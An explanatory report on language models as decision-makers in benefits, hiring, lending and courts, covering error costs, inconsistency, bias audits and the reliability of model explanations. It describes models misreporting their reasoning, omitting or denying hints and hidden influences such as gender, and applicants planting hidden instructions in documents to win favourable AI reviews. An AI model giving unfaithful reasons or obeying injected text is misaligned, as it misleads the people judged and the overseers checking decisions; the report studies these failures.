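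GPT-4o did better than the judges if a correct decision is one that follows the rule, but the same answers were worse than the judges' if a correct decision is one that experienced judges would make. People who think a judge should apply the law as written will prefer the model. Others think that good judges also respond to the person in front of them, and they may see the judges' inconsistency as wisdom.

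The choice between strict rule-following and flexibility also matters outside criminal courts. An agency may want a 28-day limit applied strictly but "good cause" interpreted more flexibly. A test of a 2024 model on one invented case can't show how current models would handle either. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said models were unlikely to replace human judges any time soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

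### What "near-optimal" leaves out

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in the models' favor, in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychology tasks. In one, players learn by trial and error which of four decks of cards pays best in the long run, and all five models beat the human players. In another, players must work out an unstated rule for matching cards, and the rule changes during the task.

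In the remaining task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour that hides a coin. Three models scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. Two of the best-scoring models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, achieved their "near-optimal" results by betting around 90% whatever the odds.

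Suppose a player has 100 points and bets 90 on the six boxes. She ends with 190 points six times in ten and 10 points the other four, for an average of 118. A bet of 25 averages only 105 but never leaves her with fewer than 75 points. The large bet is better if only the average counts, but few people would want a benefits office or a hospital to take risks based on the average alone.

Li and colleagues removed the context to isolate how the models handle uncertainty and risk, so players had no file to read, no missing letter to notice and no vaguely worded criteria to interpret. In the deck task they also saw the result of every choice, whereas an officer who refuses a claim may never see the result of that decision. The tasks are reasonable evidence about how these older models handle simple gambles, but very weak evidence about casework.

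### Average accuracy and rare, severe errors

Most of these studies report averages, which can hide a small number of disastrous decisions. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 disability claims a year and can use either its officers or a model. A severe error here means stopping the only income of someone too ill to appeal.

| | Officers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Ordinary errors | 795 | 480 |
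| Severe errors | 5 | 20 |
| Total cost if a severe error counts 10 times as much | 845 | 680 |
| Total cost if a severe error counts 50 times as much | 1,045 | 1,480 |

The model is right in 95% of cases and the officers in 92%, so the model is more accurate on average. But it makes more severe errors, and if a severe error counts more than 21 times as much as an ordinary one, the model's errors are worse in total. In that case the agency should keep its officers, unless it can identify the cases that produce severe errors and send those to a person.

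A small trial would be unlikely to reveal the difference, just as 250 prescription renewals in Utah could not rule out rare errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5 and 20 per 10,000, the agency would need about 8,700 claims in each group. The Kenyan trial, which had the same problem, recorded 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the tool group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in these events could take more than 100,000 patients.

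Suppose the agency first tries the model as an adviser, and an officer catches 15 of its 20 severe errors. The trial would record five severe errors, as many as the officers make alone. If the agency then removed the officer because the trial had gone well, all 20 of the model's severe errors would go uncorrected.

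## Does the same case get the same answer?

If that agency ran its 10,000 disability claims through the model again, the 20 severe errors might not fall on the same 20 people. A claimant's result can change for four reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of her claim:

- The agency sends the same prompt twice, and the model generates a different answer.
- A member of staff rewords the question or lists the options in another order.
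- The supplier replaces the model behind the service.
- An applicant submits text that influences the model, deliberately or not.

### The same prompt, run twice

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software then draws one of the words, usually at random. The model generates each new word from all the text so far, including the words already drawn, so one different word early in an answer can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict.

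When the temperature setting is zero, the software always picks the most likely word instead of drawing one at random, so the answer should be identical every time. In practice it sometimes isn't, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the result rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the software picks.

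How much a model's answers vary from run to run depends heavily on the case. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports asking GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and otherwise avoided a clear answer or refused to give one. At those rates, two runs would give the same kind of answer only about a third of the time. Asked whether to push a man to his death to save the others, GPT-4o said no in 89% of runs and never said yes.

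Suppose an agency uses a model to approve or reject 10,000 applications, and 2,000 of them are near the decision threshold. If 15% of those 2,000 get the opposite decision when the model is run again, 300 results depend on which run the agency uses. The agency could easily miss this, because 97% of the results stay the same. If 150 decisions change in each direction, the total number of approvals also stays the same.

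Inconsistent answers in a borderline case arguably do less harm than a clear error, since either answer may be defensible. But they favor people who reapply. If the model would approve a particular application half the time, someone who submits it three times has a seven in eight chance of at least one approval, compared with one in two for someone who submits it once.

### The same case, worded differently

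A model works from the exact text of its prompt, so rewording it can change the probabilities of the model's answers even if the meaning stays the same. An agency might ask "Should we allow this appeal?" or "Should we dismiss this appeal?" A model that leans towards the word "no" would tend to dismiss the appeal if asked the first question and allow it if asked the second.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models leaned toward answering "no" in moral dilemmas. The study compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and asked about both doing something and not doing it. Some of the dilemmas came from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and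 between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

The models also had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that benefits many people.

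If this carries over to casework, the outcome could depend on what happens by default. Doing nothing means a woman already receiving a benefit keeps getting payments, while a new claimant with the same illness never gets any. The study did not test such cases or whether people follow the models' advice.

The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier attributes them to efforts to produce what a company and its users consider good behaviour. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version before chatbot training showed neither, nor did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This is fairly direct evidence, but only for one family of models.

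*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend will kill it to end its suffering only if you say so. In the other, the friend will kill it unless you intervene. A model with a settled view on whether the deer should be killed has to answer yes to one question and no to the other. The table shows the results for five of the models.

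| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

Even these models reversed the outcome in roughly 15% to 28% of the dilemmas when only the default changed. Ordinary cases would probably produce fewer reversals, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when reasoning from different ethical theories. Eight other models gave double "no" answers on an average of about 30% of these dilemmas and 17% of a random sample from the wider pool. "No" always meant leaving things alone, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

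They also tried four changes to the prompt on the eight other models. When the models reasoned before answering, the average share of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, but double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%, so the share of consistent outcomes rose only from 64% to 72%. Having a model answer, argue against its answer and then answer again raised double "no" answers to 40%. Stating a general moral principle first reduced them to 21% on average, but raised them from 49% to 90% in one small Llama model. An agency therefore can't assume that a prompt that helped one model will help its own.

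The order and labels of the options can change a model's answer too. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list, from selection bias, a preference for a label such as "A" or "B". The required answer format can also affect the result. In the asthma test described earlier, GPT-5.2 reversed its usual advice when it had to choose a letter.

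To test for position bias, an agency can submit the same options in both orders and count how often the choice changes. Researchers often randomise the order instead, so that position doesn't favour one group on average. But the model may still reject an applicant it would have chosen if her application had come first.

Other details of the prompt have similar effects. *The Role of Roles* (Guler, Cahalane and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which changing the role assigned to ChatGPT changed its business decisions. If changing an applicant's name changes the decision, the model may be unfair as well as inconsistent.

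### A new model behind the same service

A supplier can replace a model without changing the name of the service. The agency's prompt and software stay the same, but the new model may use a different threshold, even if it ranks cases as well as the old one.

The trolley test shows how much switching models can change the answers. OpenAI's o1-mini said yes in 99.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. An agency that tested only for consistency between runs would have welcomed o1-mini, even though GPT-4o gave o1-mini's usual answer less than half the time. On the question about pushing the man, o1-mini refused to answer in 33.1% of runs, compared with 1.8% for GPT-4o. Software built to receive "approve" or "reject" may fail or fall back on a default when it receives a refusal. Because these were separate models rather than successive versions of one, the differences don't show how much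 a routine update would change the answers.

A new version of a model can decide many cases differently even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. If their errors fall on entirely different cases, the two versions give different answers in 100 cases. Two people with identical claims could then get different answers because one applied before the update and the other after it.

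### Text that influences the model

Many applicants now use a chatbot to improve their writing, and the organisation they apply to may use one to read it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this gives applicants an advantage. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and chose the one it judged stronger.

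After controlling for writing quality, the researchers found that the major models' bias towards their own summaries ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. This bias measures how much more often a model picks its own summary than an equally good one written by a person. At 82 points, the model picks its own about 91 times in 100 and the person's about 9 times.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to self-recognition, because earlier research found that models better at identifying their own text also favour it more. This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3, which preferred its own summaries to those of LLaMA 3.3 by 69% and to those of GPT-4o by 28%. It fits GPT-4o less well. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own summaries over people's but not consistently over other models', so part of its preference may be for model-written text in general.

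The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. For example, if 10 in 100 candidates who wrote their own summaries were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's model would be.

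The advantage may be smaller in a real office. The models saw only the two summaries, without the work history or a job description, and had to choose one of them. The researchers controlled for quality using measures of the text and the judgements of 18 human raters, but a summary could be better in ways that neither captured. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or having it vote together with smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Even a 63% reduction would leave an 80-point gap at about 30 points. An employer could instead ban model-written applications, but the ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who use a chatbot because they are applying in a second language.

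Some job applicants and researchers hide instructions to the model in their documents. This can work because the model receives the organisation's instructions and the submitted document as one text, and it may follow instructions in the document instead of only assessing it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden requests for favourable reviews in papers awaiting peer review. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, and another promised to withdraw a paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue for AI research, declared that hiding an instruction to obtain a good review is misconduct. Nikkei Asia's findings do not show how often the requests succeeded.

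### Human deciders vary too

People given the same file often disagree, and the same person may decide it differently on another day. Psychologists have long recognised this variation, according to Neuroscience News' *Psychological “Noise” May Reveal More About Human Thought Than Expected*. An agency that rejects a model because 3% of its results change when the same cases are run again should also measure how often its officers' decisions change.

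On some tasks, models vary much less than people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), people and three models acted as sellers in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round they set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, between 0 and 100. The standard deviation of people's prices was about 23 points, compared with 8 to 12 for the models, although average profits were similar. Across three runs of each experiment, the models' results correlated at above 0.99. In Li and colleagues' card-matching task, the models' choices were also more consistent than people's.

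A high correlation does not rule out reversed decisions near a threshold. A reserve price that moves from 20 to 21 makes little difference to a seller, but an estimated probability that moves from 49% to 51% can reverse a decision. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the auction study, says that the models often reacted more sharply than people to minor changes in the situation, but it gives no figures.

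In an office of fifty officers, some will be strict and others lenient, so their leanings partly cancel out across the caseload. When a model decides the cases, a badly worded prompt pushes them all in the same direction. A claimant who appeals to a second officer gets a fresh opinion, but running the same model again with the same prompt will mostly repeat the first answer.

### Which remedies help

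Organisations have three main ways to make a model's decisions more consistent. They can run each case several times, pay for a version that the supplier promises not to change, and carry out regression tests. In a regression test, staff run the same cases before and after every change to the model or the prompt, and examine each result that differs.

| Cause of variation | Repeated runs | Fixed version | Regression tests |
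|---|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between runs | Reveal unstable cases, and sometimes settle them | Little help | Measure how often results flip |
| Wording or order | Help only if the wording or order varies between runs | Keeps the same bias in place | Reveal it if the set includes reworded and reordered cases |
| Updated model | No help | Prevents the change until the supplier retires the version | Show which results would change |
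| Text that influences the model | Little help, because the text is the same each time | No help, and applicants have longer to learn what works | Catch only the kinds of influence that staff thought to include |

Whether repeated runs can settle a case depends on how the flips are distributed across applications. The 300 flips could arise because the model gives its less common answer about 8% of the time in each of the 2,000 borderline applications. Taking the majority answer from three runs would then reduce the flips to about 74. But the 300 flips could also come from 600 applications in which both answers are equally likely, while the other 1,400 never change. In that case, a majority vote would still leave 300 flips, despite the agency paying three times as much. The extra runs would still help find the unstable cases, because the three answers would disagree in about 450 of the 600,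 and the agency could send those to an officer.

A regression test should use the agency's own cases and compare individual results as well as totals. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* similarly compares several versions of the same model families on driving dilemmas, using nine preferences, such as saving more people or sparing those who obey the law. A benefits agency could include late appeals with and without good cause, each with the question worded both ways. To catch hidden instructions, the agency also needs to check, before giving the model any text, that the text matches what an officer would see on the page.

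## Are the decisions fair to the people judged?

Changing only the name on an application is also the standard way to test for discrimination. In a paired test, researchers submit two files that are identical except for a name or another signal of the applicant's group, and count how often the decisions differ. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s. Résumés with names typical of White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. The test is much cheaper with a language model, because an agency can run thousands of pairs before the model judges any real applicant.

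An organisation that has decided real cases can compare results across groups. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 30% of the men who apply and 22.5% of the women, the ratio is 22.5/30, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

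The four-fifths rule ignores chance. If an employer interviews 12 of 40 men and 9 of 40 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Interviewing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. The ratio can also hide a large gap in failure rates when almost everyone passes. If 98% of men and 92% of women pass, the ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, although women fail four times as often.

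A paired test shows whether the name itself changes the decision, while the ratio shows whether groups end up with different results for whatever reason, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired test on 14 models. Each model received a real job posting and an invented candidate, and decided whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. The test used 24,024 pairs per model that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans and, for 13 of the models, twice as many pairs that compared men with women. The table gives the gaps for five of the models in percentage points.

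| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

In a field experiment at 108 large American firms, human employers favoured White candidates by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured them by slightly more. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, though two of those results were weak. The last two gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are indistinguishable from zero.

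These averages understate how often a name mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, but 443 of those favoured the Black candidate and partly cancelled out the rest. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in about 15% of pairs, but the net gap was only 3 points. Some of these reversals may be chance differences between runs, though the researchers set the temperature to zero.

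Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model. They also used only one prompt, asked for one-word answers, and switched reasoning off where possible.

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested language models that search a set of résumés for the best matches to a job. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that they found many of the same race and gender disparities that researchers had documented in earlier hiring algorithms. The 2024 study is now too old to be a guide to current models.

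### AgentFairBench

An organisation may have a model reason about a case before deciding it. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether the procedure affects how models treat different groups. They wrote invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six names in turn, typical of White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The model made a yes-or-no decision and gave a score, such as 0 to 100 for a job candidate. There were four main procedures:

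- Decide directly.
- Reason step by step, then decide.
- Simulate a panel, with an advocate and a sceptic who reach a consensus.
- Request one more piece of information if needed, then decide without receiving it.

A fifth prompt, used as a control, was as long as the reasoning prompt but did not ask for reasoning, so the researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of prompt length. They also repeated identical prompts to measure how much the scores varied by chance.

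In their first draft, they treated the spread across six groups as substantial disparity because it was 2.4 times the difference between two runs. This was a mistake that other audits could easily repeat. Even when names have no effect, the spread across six groups is normally about 2.25 times the difference between two runs. Dice show the same pattern: two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest of six fair dice exceeds the lowest by about 4.1.

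The corrected analysis covers 7,909 decisions from June and August 2026. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable. Of 34 combinations of model, field and procedure, four showed a consistent difference between groups. All four were in hiring, and in each, applicants with names typical of White men scored lowest. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

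Reasoning and the simulated panel did not generally widen the differences, and the control gave similar results. Llama requested more information on 42% to 50% of hiring calls and Haiku on 8% to 17%, but neither did so significantly more often for any group.

The adverse impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one combination. When Sonnet decided directly on job applications, it advanced 50% of the candidates with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each rate comes from 48 decisions, so the two groups differ by seven decisions.

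With 24 hiring profiles and 12 in each of the other fields, the test could detect large effects but would often miss moderate ones. Haiku also approved 94% of the loans designed to be borderline, which left little room for a name to change the outcome. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no consistent difference, which is better evidence that names had no effect. Morla and colleagues say the low scores for White men are the result a replication is most likely to overturn.

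### A vendor tests its own model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs to compare nine general language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. All four authors work at Eightfold, which makes Match Score.

The accuracy figure below is the chance that a model ranks a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. Success meant an on-site interview, an offer or a job. The other columns give the lowest adverse impact ratio for any group.

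| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only general model to score above 0.8 on race, and none scored above 0.8 on race and gender combined. GPT-4o had almost perfect gender parity but failed on race, so an employer that checks only one attribute could miss a disparity in another.

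GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. Software had removed names and other personal details from the résumés, so these differences don't show that the model reacted to anyone's race. They could reflect clues to race left in the text, but also differences in experience or in the jobs people applied for.

Match Score came close to parity on the same résumés, so the gaps are not inevitable. But the comparison may favour Match Score. If employers had used it to decide whom to interview, some candidates would count as successful partly because it had rated them highly. A candidate counted as "selected" if they scored at or above the model's median, as at least half did. An employer that interviews one applicant in twenty could get quite different ratios from every model in the table.

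### Mortgages and a simple instruction

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) found larger gaps in their mortgage experiments, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real American loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, listing the applicant as Black or White with one of three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Later experiments replaced the stated race with a name or a city, or added an instruction.

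| What the prompt contained | Approval gap, percentage points | Interest rate gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name typical of a race | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City with a high or low Black population | Not significant | 0.06 |
| Race stated, "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 |
| Race stated, told to comply with fair-lending laws | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |

All the gaps disadvantaged Black applicants, and those with weak credit fared worst. At a credit score of 654, the gap in interest rates was about 0.47 percentage points when race was stated. On an average loan of $334,000, that gap would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models available in April 2024, and all of them recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

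A lender would probably not state an applicant's race in the prompt, so the row for names is closer to real use. But stating the applicant's race affected these models' decisions, even though that information should be easy to disregard.

The successful instruction was "You should use no bias in making this decision", placed before each question. It also lowered the average rate by 0.11 points for White applicants and 0.32 points for Black applicants. A lender that added the sentence would therefore offer cheaper loans to both groups, and should check whether the new rates still cover its losses.

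The same instruction may not work in another setting. Morla and colleagues cite a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, in which instructions against bias worked with bare prompts but failed when the prompt included realistic detail. Another option is to remove race from the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues did this with a separate set of approved loans, the racial gap in recommended rates disappeared after they adjusted for credit risk. A real file may still contain a name and an address, which can suggest the applicant's race.

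### Why the findings disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test different models. Gao and colleagues found opposite biases in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which came out about a year apart. Results also depend on how a study indicates race. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank from 8.5 points to 1.3 when a name replaced the stated race, so two accurate studies of the same model can report very different numbers.

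Comparing only approval rates can miss unequal treatment. Meta's Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of the mortgage applications, so there was almost no racial gap in approvals, but they still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

The wording of the task may even affect the direction of the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a widespread tendency for LLMs to score women higher, but also a study in which ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

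An average across a broad group can hide opposite effects within it. If a model adds two points for Black women and subtracts two for Black men, the average effect for Black candidates is zero. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to candidates with women's names and lower scores to candidates with Black men's names. In India, one study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect of names that signalled gender, caste or region.

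The test itself can create or hide a gap between groups. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which the effects of ties and option order were about as large as the demographic effects. If researchers always list the White candidate first, a model's preference for the first or second option can look like racial bias.

### What a name swap misses

Suppose a model rejects every applicant with a gap of more than a year in their work history and selects half of the rest. If 30% of women and 10% of men have such a gap, the model selects 35% of women and 45% of men, a ratio of 0.78. A paired test that swaps "Emily" for "James" would find no difference, because both versions have the same work history. The employer would have to decide whether the gap is relevant to the job.

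Names can also suggest more than race. Morla and colleagues confirmed that people and models could identify the intended race from every name in their study, but the names suggested social class too. One model took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% of ratings, and another did so in 100%, so a lower score for those names could have been a reaction to apparent immigration status.

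Other characteristics, such as disability, are hard to signal with a name. Bowen and colleagues stated applicants' ages directly and found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 1.6 percentage points less often for 70-year-olds than for otherwise identical 30-year-olds.

Paired tests don't show whether the decisions are correct, either. A model could make the same decision when only the name in a case is changed, and still make more mistakes about people who gave evidence through an interpreter, because their transcripts are harder to follow. A test of the model alone also leaves out the reviewer, who may correct biased advice or follow it.

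### When many organisations use the same model

Even a model that treats every group alike can harm individuals if many organisations use it. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, all five will reject about 31 of the same people (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If they use the same model with the same prompt and criteria, all five will reject the same 500.

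Real employers are somewhere in between. Human recruiters also agree about many applicants, sometimes for good reason, and employers may use different models. Using different models helps less if their errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often over 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly for employers, the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

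They also had 20 models rate résumés and compared the ratings with their own. For two average models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Human error may explain part of this correlation, because a mistaken human rating makes every sensible model look wrong in the same direction.

The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, but using different models protected applicants much less than independent choices would have.

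In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take one job. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they preferred when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to get a job when all firms used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

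### A better tool that makes everyone worse off

A shared tool can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms may each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm and still make worse hires as a result.

For example, suppose two firms each hire one person from a pool of two good candidates and one bad one. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A human recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The software is more accurate, ranking the bad candidate first 5% of the time, second 50% and last 45%. Each firm's recruiter ranks the candidates independently, but the software gives both firms the same ranking.

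| Who ranks the candidates | Firm A's good hires, per 1,000 | Firm B's good hires, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter at each firm | 740 | 740 |
| Software at A, a recruiter at B | 855 | 710 |
| The same software at both | 725 | 725 |

Firm A gains by switching to the software, and Firm B then gains by switching too, from 710 to 725. But both firms now do worse than when both used recruiters. The firm that hires second has to take the software's second choice, which is the bad candidate half the time. A recruiter would have given that firm a separate ranking.

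These numbers are invented, but Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, the same thing can happen at any level of human accuracy. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must benefit when its rival's ranking is less accurate. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem because its second choice is good too.

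Later work suggests that the loss is usually limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss must be modest if firms can choose whether to share a tool. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they use the ranking strategically instead of just following it.

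These results concern the total benefit across the market, which can be high even when the same people are turned away everywhere. An employer's own audit would not reveal this, since all five employers in the earlier example could have an adverse impact ratio of 1. Someone would have to compare their lists of rejected applicants to find the 500 people whom all five rejected.

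## Can the reasons a model gives be relied on?

People who are turned down can rarely compare their case with others, but they often get a letter with reasons. If the letter says an appeal arrived two weeks late, the appellant can reply that the decision did not reach him until 2 April. A supervisor or court can also use the reasons to check the facts and the rule. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes the duty to give reasons in EU law as a pillar of administrative law and one of the controls on public power.

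### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince a reader without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender in either version.

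Matton and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a model's explanations. For each fact in a case, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when the fact changes and how often its explanations cite that fact. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the facts that affect the answers.

A model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may not match the computation that produced the verdict. If it gives the verdict first, the written reasons can't have contributed to it. Many systems therefore have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a verdict. This often improves the verdicts, but the model may still leave out something that influenced them.

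A faithful explanation doesn't have to describe every internal step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning.
- The reasoning discloses every critical factor.
- The steps follow the appropriate standards, such as logic or the law.

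The last condition is debatable, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version of the test, the correct option was in the same position in every worked example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whatever answer the model had chosen. Across all versions of the test, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

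In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint while denying that they had seen one.

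These tests may make models look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, and that argument could then settle the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the objection but consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness a serious risk. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

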